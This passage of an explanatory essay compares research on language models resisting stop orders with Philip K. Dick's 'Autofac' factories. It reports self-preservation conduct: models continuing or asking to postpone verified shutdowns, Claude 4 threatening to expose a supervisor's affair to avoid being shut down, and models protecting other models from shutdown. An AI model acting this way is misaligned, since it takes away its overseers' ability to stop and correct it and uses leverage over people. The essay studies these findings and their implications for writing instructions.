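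Verifying the order didn't always make a model stop either. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the responses in which a model kept working came after it had confirmed that the order was genuine. Kimi, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted." It also treated a budget warning that ended with an order to stop as a reason to hurry. Other models doubted the order or gave no reason. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish the real motive.

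With the check available, models in all three settings were least likely to ignore a stop order when it told them that the team had cancelled the task and would not use their changes. A model trying to finish a job has no reason to continue once the job is cancelled. O'Neill tells the factory representative almost the same thing when he says that the war is over, but the network's job was never to win the war.

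### Survival or unfinished work

The argument over these experiments closely resembles the one over Dick's factories. In 1976 Dick credited the factories with something like an instinct for survival, but an order to keep people supplied can explain most of the plot. In both cases, a machine that keeps working when people want it to stop looks much the same from outside, whichever explanation is true.

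Some results with language models are harder to explain as unfinished work. In a test by the AI company Anthropic, its model Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Many models did the same when the researchers gave them no particular goal and said that the replacement would have the same aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up.

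In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying human loyalty from their training data, or showing "something resembling AI solidarity." Neither explanation would apply to the autofacs, which bomb one another for thirteen months.

The DeepMind team's last experiment can separate the two motives by telling the machine to stop after it has finished its work. A machine that resists only to complete its work should then comply, and the models did once they had finished their maths problems. Nobody can run this test on Dick's network, because the settlers need food every day and the job of supplying them never ends. Doing that job requires staying in operation, so the factories would resist just as strongly without any wish to survive.

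A model's motive for resisting a stop order still matters to anyone writing its instructions. If the model is trying to finish a task, telling it that the stop order comes first can solve much of the problem, as it did for Gemini. The Institute did the opposite when it gave the network priority over people. If a system values its own survival, it would also resist an instruction to put people first.
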